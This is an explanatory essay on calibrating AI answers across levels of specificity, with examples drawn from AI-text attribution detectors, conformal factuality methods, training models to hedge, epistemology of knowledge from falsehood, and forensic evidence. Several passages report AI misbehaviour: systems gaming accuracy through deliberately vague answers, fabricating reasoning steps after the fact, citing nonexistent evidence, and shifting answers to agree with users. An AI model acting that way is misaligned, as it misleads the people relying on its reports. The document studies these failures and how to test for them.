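When a system doesn't give a full list of probabilities, one substitute is to ask it the same question many times and count how often the answers agree at each level of detail. If 20 answers name A1 seven times, A2 six times, B1 four times and B2 three times, agreement is 35% on A1, 65% on lab A and 100% on AI authorship. Counting also shows which part of "probably March 10, 1879" is in doubt. If all 20 answers say 1879, 19 say March and only five say the 10th, the doubt is about the day.

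Asking the model how confident it is in each version takes less compute. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) found in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* that this worked better than measures based on the probabilities a model assigns to its own words.

Someone has to check the confidence figures, whatever their source, against cases with known answers, because a model can give the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20. The checker groups the answers at one level of specificity by confidence, then compares each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The average gap is the *expected calibration error*. The check has to be repeated for each level.

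### Why one check is not enough

Suppose we run a detector on equal numbers of AI-written stories and news articles. The table compares the detector's probability for each source with how often that source is the author.

| Source | Stories, stated | Stories, actual | News, stated | News, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
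| B2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Lab A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Lab B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The detector's probabilities for individual models all pass the check, but its probabilities for labs fail. For instance, it always gives A1 a probability of 0.30, and A1 wrote 30% of the texts overall. But when it gives a lab 0.60, that lab is the source 70% of the time, and when it gives a lab 0.40, that lab is the source 30% of the time. The errors for A1 are in opposite directions for stories and news, so they cancel when the two are pooled, but they don't cancel in the lab totals.

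A model can also be well calibrated on broad categories but poorly calibrated on specific ones. *H²EDL* (2026) compares two image classifiers on photographs of aircraft. Their calibration errors were statistically indistinguishable at the coarsest level, but at the finest level they were 8.6% and 24.1% after the longer of two training schedules. A check of only the broad categories would have missed this difference.

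A classifier can achieve a low calibration error without skill by never being confident. On images of skin lesions, one rival method in *H²EDL* had a slightly lower calibration error at the finest level than the proposed method (14.9% against 16.0%), but its accuracy at that level was the lowest of any method, at 29.3%.

Errors can cancel even in a check on the final decision. Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026), in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, consider a system that predicts how well a decision will turn out on average. They prove that the gap between the predicted and actual results splits exactly into one contribution from each branching point of the tree. In their four-leaf example, the top branching point contributes +0.1, one of the lower ones −0.1 and the other 0. The total gap is zero, so the system passes, although its probabilities are wrong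 at two of the three branching points. These errors matter when someone uses the same probabilities for another purpose or wants to know which part of the system to repair.

Their remedy is to check each contribution before adding it to the others, and to skip branchings that can't affect the decision. Someone complaining to lab A, for example, can skip the branching between A1 and A2. Checking every possible use isn't realistic. Futami and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions, the number of samples needed to test the complete set of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of classes.

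### The expected-score rule

Let p be the probability that an answer is right, g what it earns if it is right and c what it loses if it is wrong. The expected score is

p × g − (1 − p) × c = p(g + c) − c

The table applies this to the running example, using the information values from the previous section for g.

| Answer | p | g | Expected score, c = 0 | Expected score, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
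| A1 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.34 | −0.32 |
| Lab A | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.35 | −0.03 |
| AI-written | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| No answer | n/a | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty for errors, "lab A" is slightly better than "A1", but moving 0.02 of probability from A2 to A1 would reverse their order. At a penalty of about 0.64, "AI-written" replaces "lab A" as the best answer. When the penalty equals the score for a perfect answer, "AI-written" is the only answer better than giving no answer. Above a penalty of about 3.4, it is best not to answer.

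Rearranging the formula shows when a detail is worth adding. If F is the finer answer and C the coarser one, F has the higher expected score when

P(F) / P(C) > (g of C + c) / (g of F + c)

The left side is the probability that the detail is right, given that the broader answer is right. For A1 and lab A, it is 0.34/0.62, or 0.55. The right side is 0.57 with no penalty and 0.79 when c is 1, and it approaches 1 as the penalty grows. So no matter how sure the detector is of the lab, it should name the model only if it can distinguish that model from the lab's other models often enough.

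The values of g and c depend on the scoring measure, so the best answer can change with the measure. *Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification* gives an example in which a category has a probability of 0.75 and its likeliest leaf has 0.35. Under F1, naming that leaf scores 0.55 on average, and stopping at the category scores 0.50. The common practice of giving the most specific answer with a probability above 0.5 would mean stopping at the category, which scores lower. In the running example, "A1" also scores higher than "lab A" under F1, by 0.64 to 0.63.

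### Using the costs of a real decision

When somebody knows what the answer is for, the costs of that decision should replace the information values.

Suppose the magazine editor would reject any AI-written submission. Rejecting this one has a 0.96 probability of being right, so it makes sense unless wronging a human writer is more than 24 times as bad as rejecting an AI text is good (0.96/0.04). Some editors will think it is. For the person who wants to complain to lab A, the same ratio is only 1.6 (0.62/0.38). Complaining is reasonable if a misdirected complaint would require little more than an apology, but not if it might lead to a lawsuit.

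Engineers at lab A who already know that the text is theirs have much less to lose from a wrong answer. They should want the specific answer, A1, even though it has only a 55% chance of being right, because a wrong guess just means searching A1's logs before turning to A2.

These cases also show why giving every error the same penalty is too crude. It is more accurate to multiply the probability of each possible truth by the value of acting on the answer if that were the truth, then add up the results.

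### The climbing rule

When there are thousands of cases, nobody will work out the costs of each. Hierarchical selective classification, the method of Goren and colleagues, uses one confidence threshold for all of them. Its main version, *climbing*, works as follows:

1. Correct the leaf probabilities by temperature scaling and add them up for every broader category.
2. Start at the most probable leaf.
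3. If its probability is below the threshold, move to its parent. Repeat until an answer reaches the threshold.

In the running example, the rule starts at A1 with 0.34. A threshold of 0.5 moves it up to "lab A", 0.9 to "AI-written", and 0.97 to the root, which amounts to no answer. Because the rule only moves up a single branch, a correct answer stays correct as the threshold rises, and a wrong one may become correct.

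The user picks a target accuracy, say 90%, and the method sets the threshold using a *calibration set* of cases with known answers. For each case, it finds the lowest threshold that would have made the answer correct, which is 0 if the leaf was already right. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, it uses the 90th smallest of these thresholds. The lowest threshold that works for a new case from the same source is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 gaps around the 99 known ones, so the 90th has a 90% chance of being high enough.

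That figure is an average over possible calibration sets. With any one set of 99 cases, the real accuracy will be within about five points of the target nine times out of ten, according to the formula from Goren and colleagues. With 5,000 cases, the margin shrinks to less than one point. The guarantee also covers all answers together, so a system that meets a 90% target may be right much less often when it names an exact model.

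The method was tested on 1,115 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One classifier, ViT-L/16-384, had an error rate of 0.13 when it always gave the most specific label, a leaf. With a threshold of 0.77, its error rate fell to 0.04, and its coverage, the average information value of its answers, fell from 1 to 0.8.

Across all the classifiers, climbing reduced the average error over all thresholds by about 15% compared with withholding uncertain answers. When the researchers counted near misses as less serious errors, so that calling a Labrador a "golden retriever" was a smaller error than calling it a "snake", the improvement was under 5%. Part of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding mistakes that some users wouldn't mind much.

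The idea goes back to *Hedging Your Bets* (Deng, Krause and colleagues, 2012), which proposed DARTS (Dual Accuracy Reward Trade-off Search) for image recognition. *Level Selector Network for Optimizing Accuracy Specificity Trade Offs* (Iqbal, 2019) summarizes DARTS as taking the leaf probabilities, a required accuracy and the tree, and selecting a level for each image. To find the most informative answers that still meet the accuracy requirement, DARTS chooses the answer with the highest p(g + λ) for each image, where λ is a number adjusted until the accuracy is high enough. This is the expected-score rule again, with λ as the penalty for an error.

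Goren and colleagues compared their threshold method with DARTS. At a 95% target, their method missed by 0.02 points on average and DARTS by 0.69, with nearly the same coverage (0.76 and 0.74). At a 99% target, their method had coverage of 0.40 and DARTS had 0.22.

### Climbing up or working down

Another method starts at the root and keeps moving to the most probable child as long as that child reaches the threshold. This usually, but not always, gives the same answer as climbing. Suppose the probabilities are 0.34 for A1, 0.06 for A2, 0.30 for B1, 0.26 for B2 and 0.04 for a human. The most probable model is A1, from lab A, but lab B is more probable than lab A, by 0.56 to 0.40.

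With a threshold of 0.5, climbing from A1 passes lab A (0.40) and stops at "AI-written". Working down stops at "lab B", which is more specific and still more likely than not. With a threshold of 0.35, climbing stops at "lab A" and working down stops at "lab B", so the two rules contradict each other. A threshold above 0.5 prevents this, because two labs can't both have more than half the probability.

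If the probabilities are right, the complainant should write to lab B. Yet in the ImageNet tests, climbing did better than a rule that picks the most specific category above the threshold from anywhere in the tree. Goren and colleagues suggest that this is because most classifiers learn to identify leaves, so the top leaf carries information that the sums lose. But their main comparison exaggerates the difference because it applies temperature scaling only to climbing. When both rules use it, the gap shrinks by about four fifths. The choice of rule seems to matter less than the quality of the probabilities.

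### Free text: deleting claims or broadening them

A paragraph of prose has no ready-made tree, and it usually contains many claims with different degrees of support. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one and removes those below a threshold. One of the scores counts how often a claim reappears when the model answers the question five more times. The threshold is set using a calibration set, much as it is for climbing, to guarantee with a chosen probability that everything left in the answer is correct.

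Mohri and Hashimoto tested this method on answers by GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three datasets. In short biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claims from roughly 25% to 80%. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 points. Each calibration set had only 25 questions, and the accuracy achieved varied between sets with a standard deviation of about nine points. They also warn that a strict target may leave an answer uninformative or empty.

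Deleting uncertain claims can't produce a broader claim that wasn't in the original. If a biography says that someone was born on July 30, 1942, and only the year is certain, deleting the date removes the year too. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, rewrite the claim instead. They take 100 answers to a question and group those that mean the same. They start with the largest group and add the others in order of similarity. For example, if the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, they add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more frequent. At each stage, a language model writes one claim that covers the groups included so far and excludes the rest.

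A calibration set determines what share of the 100 answers the claim must cover. The method uses statistical tests to choose this share because the rewriting model doesn't always make each claim broader than the last. On two question sets, accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range. Telling the original model to be less specific worked poorly, because it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" regardless of the confidence specified in the instruction.

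Two methods from 2026 apply the same idea to each claim in a long answer. Goren and colleagues call theirs *selective abstraction*. For every claim with low confidence, the model writes a series of broader versions, and the system keeps the most specific one whose confidence reaches the threshold. In their example, Google's chatbot Bard wrote in 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The first such pictures were taken nearly two decades earlier, but the broader claim that the telescope has taken pictures of such a planet would have been correct.

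Across five models, selective abstraction had a lower average error than deletion when both retained the same amount of information, by 21% on biographies and 13% on questions about a range of subjects. Compared with asking the model to revise each doubtful claim freely, it reduced error by 7% on biographies and 8% on the questions.

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allows three options for each claim: keep it, replace it with one broader version, or drop it. A supported claim earns 1 point in its original form and 0.6 in its broader form, and an unsupported claim loses 1 point in either form. Under the expected-score rule, the detail is worth keeping only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right when the broader version is right. This threshold is 1.6/2, the difference between the right and wrong scores for the broader version divided by the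 same difference for the original.

In 11,705 claims by GPT-5.4, this raised the share with adequate support from 92.3% to 98.7% and the average score from 0.846 to 0.913. Deletion alone reached 0.902, so most of the gain came from identifying the weak claims and little from broadening them. Refusing whole answers scored 0.607, far below the 0.846 for leaving the claims unchanged. Huang and colleagues don't claim a full guarantee, because they used the same calibration data to choose between thresholds and to check them.

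### Training a model to choose the level

All these methods edit or combine answers after the model produces them. Ellinger and Groh instead tried to train models to give a single answer with the right level of detail.

The researchers began with the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 well-known people. They asked each model every question 20 times and looked for the most specific value that at least 16 of the answers shared. If the answers gave different days in 1879, they trained the model to answer "1879". If fewer than 16 answers shared any value, they trained it to answer "I don't know". They ignored whether the shared value was true, because they wanted to teach each model to state what its answers already agreed on.

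For other kinds of question, such as who wrote a book, they used GRANOLA, which gives correct answers at several levels of detail. An answer passed if the model ranked the correct answer above 20 wrong ones at that level and at every broader level. The most specific answer that passed became the training target.

The researchers scored the results with their utility function, the expected-score rule with c set to 1. A correct year scores 0.54 and a correct day scores 1, so adding the day raises the expected score when the day has more than a 77% chance of being right given the year (1.54/2). The requirement of 16 out of 20 (80%) is close to this threshold, but they applied it at every level and didn't retrain the models with other values.

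The table gives the average utility, multiplied by 100. "Best fixed level" means cutting every answer back to the same level of detail, such as the year, using the level that scored highest in hindsight. DRAG, which combines several answers, used 20 per question.

| Model and questions | Untrained | Best fixed level | DRAG | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B, dates | −73.5 | 3.4 | −35.8 | 3.5 |
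| LFM2.5-1.2B, places | −34.1 | −7.8 | −34.7 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B, dates | −23.8 | 15.0 | −32.6 | 29.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B, places | −12.0 | −4.0 | 16.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, dates | 20.0 | 29.3 | 36.1 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, places | −19.3 | −7.8 | 18.0 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, dates | −2.6 | 29.9 | 20.0 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, places | 19.2 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 16.5 |

Training improved the score in seven of the eight comparisons with the untrained model. The three smaller models, once trained, also beat the best fixed level every time, though only narrowly for LFM2.5 on dates. So these models had learned more than to be vaguer on every question.

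Gemma, the largest of the four models, gained less from training. Answering at a fixed level of detail did better than training on both kinds of question. On places, the untrained model scored 33.0 when asked for the most specific answer it could give reliably, twice the trained model's score. On types of question it hadn't trained on, Gemma became more accurate, but its new answers still lost to its old ones more often than they won. In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons that the new answers lost, Gemma had replaced "I don't know" with something false. All four models are small by current standards, and the results for Gemma don't suggest that the strongest models would benefit much.

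There is better evidence that the models learned to adapt. On three other sets of questions, all four were more likely to give a broader answer when the untrained model had been less confident. But training also reinforces the model's consistent errors, such as a false year that appears in 16 of 20 answers. The study covers only short factual questions in English, with one main training run per model.

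### Hiding in vagueness

A broad answer is rarely wrong, so a system can look trustworthy by giving very vague answers. For example, Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims at different levels of confidence. Given the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994, it changed the date to "in the year 1994" at a moderate level. At a higher level, it replaced the date with the uninformative phrase "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

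The usual approach is to report accuracy and retained detail together. Results from Huang and colleagues show why both are necessary. Refusing whole answers left 98.3% of the remaining claims adequately supported, almost the same as the 98.7% for their method, but it retained only 63% of the original detail, compared with 94% for their method.

Readers may not mind some loss of detail. Goren and colleagues found that people and language models generally preferred the less specific answers over the originals, though the strength of this preference depended on which model wrote the answers.

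Asking for a probability at every level of specificity avoids much of the problem, because the detector doesn't have to choose a level and each reader can weigh the possible mistakes for themselves. It is still hard to tell whether a system could have given a more specific answer. The ranking test that Ellinger and Groh used in training could help. If a model reliably picks the right city from a list but names only the country when asked, its answer may be vaguer than it needs to be. They caution, however, that picking the right answer from a list doesn't prove that the model could have produced it unaided.

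### When new cases differ from the calibration set

The guarantees for climbing, deletion and rewriting all assume that new cases resemble the calibration set. Technically, the cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as if someone had shuffled old and new together. The release of a new AI model is enough to break this assumption.

Suppose a detector's answers are right for 95% of texts by familiar models and 45% of texts by new ones. If new models wrote 10% of the calibration set, overall accuracy is 90%, and the detector meets its target. If new models later write 40% of the texts, accuracy falls to 75% with the same threshold and the same stated guarantee. Even at the start, the 90% figure overstated the accuracy for texts by new models, which was only 45%.

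The obvious remedy is to recalibrate often on recent cases and to check unfamiliar sources separately. A few cases can be enough, because the method of Goren and colleagues works with a calibration set of any size, though a smaller set gives a wider margin. But recalibrating requires labelled examples from the new models, which are hard to get in the first weeks after a release.

Backing off to a broader answer also gives some protection by itself against errors on unfamiliar cases, because they may still belong to a familiar broad category. *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (2022) tested a rule that gives the most specific answer whose probability is above a single threshold. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the rule was right for 73% of images from outside the training distribution and 74% of ordinary ones. In a variant with a separate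 threshold at each branching, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 82.75% to 74.46%, while the average distance in the tree between the answer and the truth hardly changed. The protection also depends on the probabilities for the broad categories staying reliable on unfamiliar cases. They were not reliable when the detectors that Desai and colleagues tested confidently assigned texts by Kimi K3, which came from a new lab, to an old one.

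## Whether a wrong detail discredits the verdict

Suppose a detector answers "AI-written, by A1", but A1 did not write the text. One reaction is to reject the whole answer, on the grounds that a detector that names the wrong model has misread the text, so if "AI-written" is true, the detector got it right by luck. Lawyers argue this way when they catch a witness in one error and ask the jury to doubt the rest of the testimony.

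The other reaction is to discard the name but keep the verdict that the text is AI-written. Telling AI prose from human prose is a different task from telling A1 from A2, and the two may rely on largely different evidence. Similarly, a doctor can be right that a bone is broken but wrong about how it happened.

Which reaction is right depends on how much of the verdict's support relied on the detail, and this is easy to calculate for nested levels.

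### What a failed detail costs a nested verdict

Let V be the verdict and D a detail that entails it. By the addition law from the first section, the probability that V is true and D is false is P(V) − P(D). To get the probability of V once D has turned out false, we divide by the probability that D is false:

P(V given not D) = (P(V) − P(D)) / (1 − P(D))

In the running example, "AI-written" has a probability of 0.96 and A1 has 0.34. Without A1, the verdict has

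(0.96 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.62 / 0.66 = 0.94

The wrong name lowers the probability of "AI-written" by only about two percentage points. The drop would be larger if the detector had given A1 a probability of 0.90 and the other three models 0.06 between them. "AI-written" would still start at 0.96, but ruling out A1 would lower it to 0.06/0.10, or 0.60, because nearly all of its probability came from A1.

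The damage also depends on which verdict the reader cares about. With the original figures, "lab A" falls from 0.62 to 0.42 and "lab B" rises from 0.34 to 0.52. The editor doesn't need to change anything, but the complainant now has the wrong company.

The formula accounts only for D being false, but how we learn that it is false often matters more. If A1 is ruled out because it was released after the text appeared, the text's date may rule out other models too. If A2 and B1 were also released too late, only B2 (0.14) and the human (0.04) remain, and the probability of "AI-written" drops to 0.14/0.18, or 0.78. If the text is older than all four models, that probability drops to zero.

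The formula also assumes that the detector's probabilities are accurate, and people who would throw out the whole answer have some reason to question that. A well-calibrated detector that gives A1 a probability of 0.34 will get the name wrong about two times in three, so one miss is unsurprising. At 0.99 it should miss about once in a hundred times, so two misses in the first ten cases would be a good reason to doubt all its probabilities, including the one for the verdict.

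### Knowledge from falsehood

Philosophers have long debated a similar question, whether someone can know a conclusion they reached through a false step. The debate grew out of Gettier's (1963) attack on the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* describes this attack. In one of Gettier's cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. Smith's conclusion is true and he had good reason to believe it, but he doesn't seem to have known it.

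One reply is that knowledge can't rest on false lemmas, or false intermediate steps. *Defeating Luzzi's dilemma*, a paper on this debate, traces versions of this reply to Michael Clark, who required that a belief have no false grounds, and to Gilbert Harman, who held that reasoning which essentially involves a false conclusion can't give knowledge. By this standard, a detector's verdict that a text is AI-written isn't knowledge if it was inferred from the false conclusion that A1 wrote the text.

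Ted Warfield offered counterexamples in 2005. In one, a speaker counts 53 people in the audience and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. There are really 52 people, and the speaker counted one of them twice because that person changed seats. The speaker still seems to know that there are enough handouts.

Peter Klein defended the same idea in 2008. In his example, someone concludes that they have an appointment on Monday because they remember their secretary telling them so on Friday, when the secretary actually told them on Thursday. As Rodrigues (2017) explains in *Revisiting knowledge from Falsehood*, Klein calls such a belief a useful falsehood if the person is justified in holding it, it is essential to producing the conclusion, and it entails a truth that supports the conclusion and is itself supported by the person's evidence. "My secretary told me on Friday" entails "my secretary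 told me", which is enough to support the conclusion. In the same way, "A1 wrote this" entails "an AI wrote this".

Critics reply that the knowledge in these cases doesn't depend on the falsehood. In *Counter Closure and Knowledge despite Falsehood*, Ball and Blome-Tillmann imagine that someone who has counted the audience fifteen times tells the speaker that the number is certainly not 53. The speaker still wouldn't worry about running out of handouts. The belief that there are enough must have rested on "about 53" all along, which makes it knowledge *despite* a falsehood.

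They contrast the speaker with Bill, who wonders whether to take a winter coat to Toronto, where the average low in March is −5°C. Bill misremembers the formula for converting to Fahrenheit and also mistypes the numbers. The errors happen to offset each other, so he gets 18°F instead of the correct 23°F and decides to take the coat. If he had typed the numbers correctly, the wrong formula would have given 49°F and he would have left the coat at home. Bill is right about the coat, but he doesn't know that he needs it.

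Montminy (2014) argues in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood* that the conclusion has to survive the discovery that the detail is false. In another of Warfield's examples, a person with a 7 pm meeting has a watch that shows 2:58 when it is really 2:56. The conclusion "I'm not late" survives if the owner has reason to think that the watch is roughly right even when it isn't exactly right. Schnee's *There Is No Knowledge from Falsehood* describes a case in which the conclusion would not survive. Ellie's watch shows 6:30 at 6:32, and she concludes that her favourite show, which runs from six to seven, is on. But she knows that when this watch is wrong, it is usually off by an hour or more, so her conclusion is true only by luck.

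Whether a wrong detail discredits the verdict therefore depends largely on how the source tends to err, which researchers can measure for AI systems. When Fable 5.2 named the wrong model, the error was usually small, because it named an older model from the same lab. When the strongest detectors attributed Kimi K3's texts to Claude, they made a serious error for anyone asking about the lab, but they were still right that an AI wrote the texts.

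Rodrigues has two further objections to Klein. The first is that a useful falsehood may not have to be close to the truth. A child whose parents say that Santa will bring presents can apparently know that there will be presents on Christmas morning, although a world with Santa in it is very unlike ours. The second is that the person never reasons from the unstated truth, so it is hard to see how that truth could make the inference a good one. Elgin (2019), in *Epistemically Useful Falsehoods*, is more favourable to false premises than Klein and argues that they sometimes help by leaving out complications that would hide how the evidence bears on the conclusion.

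Most people seem to agree with Warfield and Klein about the cases, though perhaps not about the theory. In *Knowledge From Falsehood*, Turri gave 240 US adults one of two short stories, one about the colour of a dress and the other about an animal. In the animal story, Michelle opens a present, sees what looks like a baby gerbil and says, "Gerbils are rodents, so it is a rodent." Depending on the version, the animal was a gerbil, a baby mouse or a pygmy possum, which isn't a rodent. When the specific claim was false and the broad one true, as with the mouse, participants denied that the character knew the specific claim, but they accepted that the character knew the broad one about as readily as when both were true.

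Turri notes that people judge differently when luck is involved. In earlier research, people considered a woman who had just bought a fake diamond and put it in her pocket, where her grandmother had once sewn a real diamond into the lining. They denied that the woman knew she had a diamond in her pocket.

### Three ways a detail can be connected to a verdict

The formula doesn't apply to most causes and pieces of evidence, because they don't nest under the verdict. For these, the effect of a false detail depends on how the system arrived at it.

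The system may have inferred the verdict from the detail. *From Small to Large* (2026) reproduces a smaller and a larger Qwen model's answers to the same medical exam question. Both explanations are fluent and confident, with the same length and form, but they differ on one anatomical fact that decides the answer. If a detail like this is false, the verdict should be considered only as probable as the remaining evidence makes it.

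Alternatively, the verdict and the detail may come from the same source, as "about three o'clock" and "2:58" both come from the watch. A detector might get both "AI-written" and "A1" from the same turns of phrase. The verdict can still be credible when the detail is false, as long as the source is reliable at the broader level. But if the source is worthless, like a stopped watch, it doesn't support the verdict either.

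Third, the system may have reached the verdict first and then produced the detail to go with it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that systems rewarded only for correct final answers tend to ignore or fabricate the steps in between, and may cite facts that the answer doesn't depend on. This could explain why a detector that rightly calls a picture AI-made sometimes points to flaws that aren't there. A detail of this kind contributed nothing to the verdict, so whether it is true has no bearing on whether the verdict is right. The reader has to rely instead on the system's record with similar verdicts.

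Explanations from these three routes can look identical, but experiments can help tell them apart. An example of such an explanation is "AI-written, as the mixed curly and straight apostrophes show".

1. Remove the cited evidence. Make all the apostrophes straight and submit the text in a new session. If the system becomes much less confident that the text is AI-written, the verdict depended on the apostrophes. If nothing changes, the verdict did not need them.
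2. Change the evidence. Put mixed apostrophes into texts that are known to be human. If the system starts calling these texts AI-written, it is inferring the verdict from the apostrophes. To test for a common source, rephrase the sentences that seem typical of A1. If "AI-written" and "A1" both become less likely, they probably share that source.
3. Ask again. Run the question many times, and in some runs ask for the verdict alone. If the verdict stays the same while the reasons keep changing, the system may be composing the reasons afterwards. A further check is to tell it that the text is human and ask for the evidence. A system that finds equally confident reasons for the opposite verdict is fitting its reasons to the verdict.

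Editing the text is safer than telling the model that its evidence is false, because the model may change its answer just to agree with the user.

A verdict may have depended partly on a detail even if it still holds when the detail is removed. Montminy discusses a case in which Smith believes that someone in the office owns a Ford, because two colleagues, Nogot and Havit, each seem to own one. Nogot is only pretending, but Havit does own a Ford. Smith based his conclusion on both beliefs, and it still holds without the false one. Removing a detail therefore can't fully show how the system reached its verdict, but it does show whether the verdict holds without that detail, which is usually what the reader needs to know.

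### Discounting the verdict

Running these experiments on every answer would take too much work. Reviewers can instead check a batch of past answers, say 200, and count how often the verdict was right when the details were correct and how often it was right when they weren't.

| Details | Verdict right | Verdict wrong | Total | Share of verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 88 | 2 | 90 | 98% |
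| Unsound | 92 | 18 | 110 | 84% |
| All | 180 | 20 | 200 | 90% |

Before checking the details of a new answer, a reader should be 90% confident in its verdict. Finding an unsound detail should lower that to 84%, and finding that the details are sound should raise it to 98%. But discarding every answer with an unsound detail would reject 92 right verdicts to avoid 18 wrong ones.

Whether 84% is enough depends on how much harm a mistake does. By the expected-score rule, acting on a verdict with unsound details makes sense if a wrong verdict does at most about five times as much harm as a right one does good (92/18). With sound details, the limit is 44 times (88/2). An editor who thinks that wronging a human writer is ten times as bad as catching an AI text is good should act on the verdicts with sound details and have a person check the others.

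Rechecking the 110 answers with unsound details is also an efficient use of the person's time, because it would cover 18 of the 20 wrong verdicts, while rechecking 110 answers at random would cover about 11.

Discarding the verdict is sometimes right. If 84% of the texts in the "unsound" row were AI-written, always answering "AI-written" would do just as well, and the detector's verdicts on those texts would add nothing.

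### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Real figures for a table like this have to come from studies that check the reasoning as well as the answer. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analysed 10,734 reasoning traces from three older models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions from three established test sets, ARC, GSM8K and HotpotQA. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning, which the study defined as a score below 0.8 on its own scale. The average was lowest on ARC, at 51%, and highest on HotpotQA, at 68%.

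These percentages correspond to the 51% of right verdicts (92 of 180) that had unsound details in the example. They show that correct answers often come with flawed reasoning, but how far a flaw should lower a reader's confidence also depends on how often wrong answers have flawed reasoning. If right and wrong answers had flawed reasoning equally often, a reader would learn nothing about the verdict from finding a flaw.

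*GRACE* reports how often a model's answer is right when its reasoning isn't. Human annotators labelled every step in 437 traces from ten models. Among traces with an unfaithful step, the answer was right in 47.3% of those for logical deduction and 51.6% of those for questions that require facts from several passages. Both figures are far below the 84% in the invented example. However, the researchers chose traces on which automatic judges had disagreed, so the figures may not hold for ordinary answers. They also found that rewarding faithful steps during training improved accuracy, which suggests that sound reasoning helps models reach the right answer.

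Models can be right despite bad reasoning partly because they sometimes have another way to reach the answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) studied solutions that reach the correct answer through a jump that the earlier steps don't justify. The researchers had models give only a final answer, without reasoning, and collected the most likely candidates. For the solutions with unjustified jumps, the correct answer was among the candidates 83% of the time. Lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation, because the possible answers included every whole number from 0 to 999 in one test and algebraic expressions in another. However, the result doesn't show that the models could pick the correct answer out of the candidates.

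A model can also get a good result with a wrong explanation, or a bad result with a sound one. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model tune software over repeated rounds and explain each change. In one task, the model adjusted how a compiler translates programs for the processor, where the available measurements reveal little about what is happening inside the chip. 72% of its changes improved performance, but only 41% of its explanations matched the measurements. In one case, the model tried to speed up a program by reducing cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed.

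The other task was choosing settings for training neural networks, where the measurements are more direct. 90% of the explanations matched, but only 60% of the changes helped. In one round the model correctly identified why training had become unstable, but its remedy raised the error on held-out data from 0.77 to 1.17. The two tasks differ in many ways, and Chacón Sartori doesn't claim that the quality of the measurements caused the reversal.

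There is less evidence on whether right answers with wrong reasons hold up when conditions change, but there is reason for concern. A compiler setting that works for an unknown reason may stop working on a different chip, and an engineer who believes the explanation about cache misses won't see why. One kind of error *GRACE* records is using outside knowledge that the source text doesn't support. A model that answers from memory could easily repeat an old fact after someone updates the text. Opus 5.5's argument that a date before 2022 points to a human author probably works well on untouched old essays, but it failed badly when a model had rewritten a human's ideas.

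Testers can't detect this weakness from a system's record on familiar cases, so they have to create cases in which the truth changes but the misleading clue stays. They could have a current model rewrite an old essay but keep its date, or they could alter the key fact in a source document. If the system repeats its old verdict, its earlier success is a poor guide to how it will do on new cases.

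## Forensic judgments about who or what made a text or image

Forensic scientists have long separated broad findings from narrow ones by distinguishing *class characteristics*, which a group of objects shares, from *individual characteristics*, which one object picks up through its own history. The tread pattern of a shoeprint is a class characteristic, since the factory may have made 50,000 pairs with the same sole. A cut in the heel from broken glass is an individual characteristic, and a clear match there can point to one shoe.

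An AI model's stylistic habits are class characteristics. Everyone who uses the model gets prose with much the same habits, so even identifying the model perfectly would leave a huge number of people who could have typed the prompt.

### Source, activity and offence

In *A hierarchy of propositions*, Cook, Evett and colleagues (1998) sorted the claims in a criminal case by whether they concern a *source*, an *activity* or an *offence*. If a man has glass fragments on his jacket after a shop burglary, the claim that the glass came from the shop's broken window concerns its source. The claim that he smashed the window concerns an activity. The claim that he committed the burglary concerns an offence and is for the court to decide.

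These levels don't nest the way lab, family and model do. For example, the man could have smashed the window even if the glass on his jacket came from a bottle.

Evidence can be strong on where something came from and useless for deciding what someone did. The usual measure of its strength is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the finding if one account is true divided by its probability if a rival account is true. Suppose glass found on a man matches a broken window. If glass from that window would certainly match, and one in 1,000 other pieces of glass would match too, the ratio for the source is 1,000. But the man may say he was standing next to the person who broke the window. If a bystander would pick up as many fragments as the culprit, the ratio between those two accounts is 1. A more precise analysis of the glass wouldn't help, because the glass came from the window under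 both accounts.

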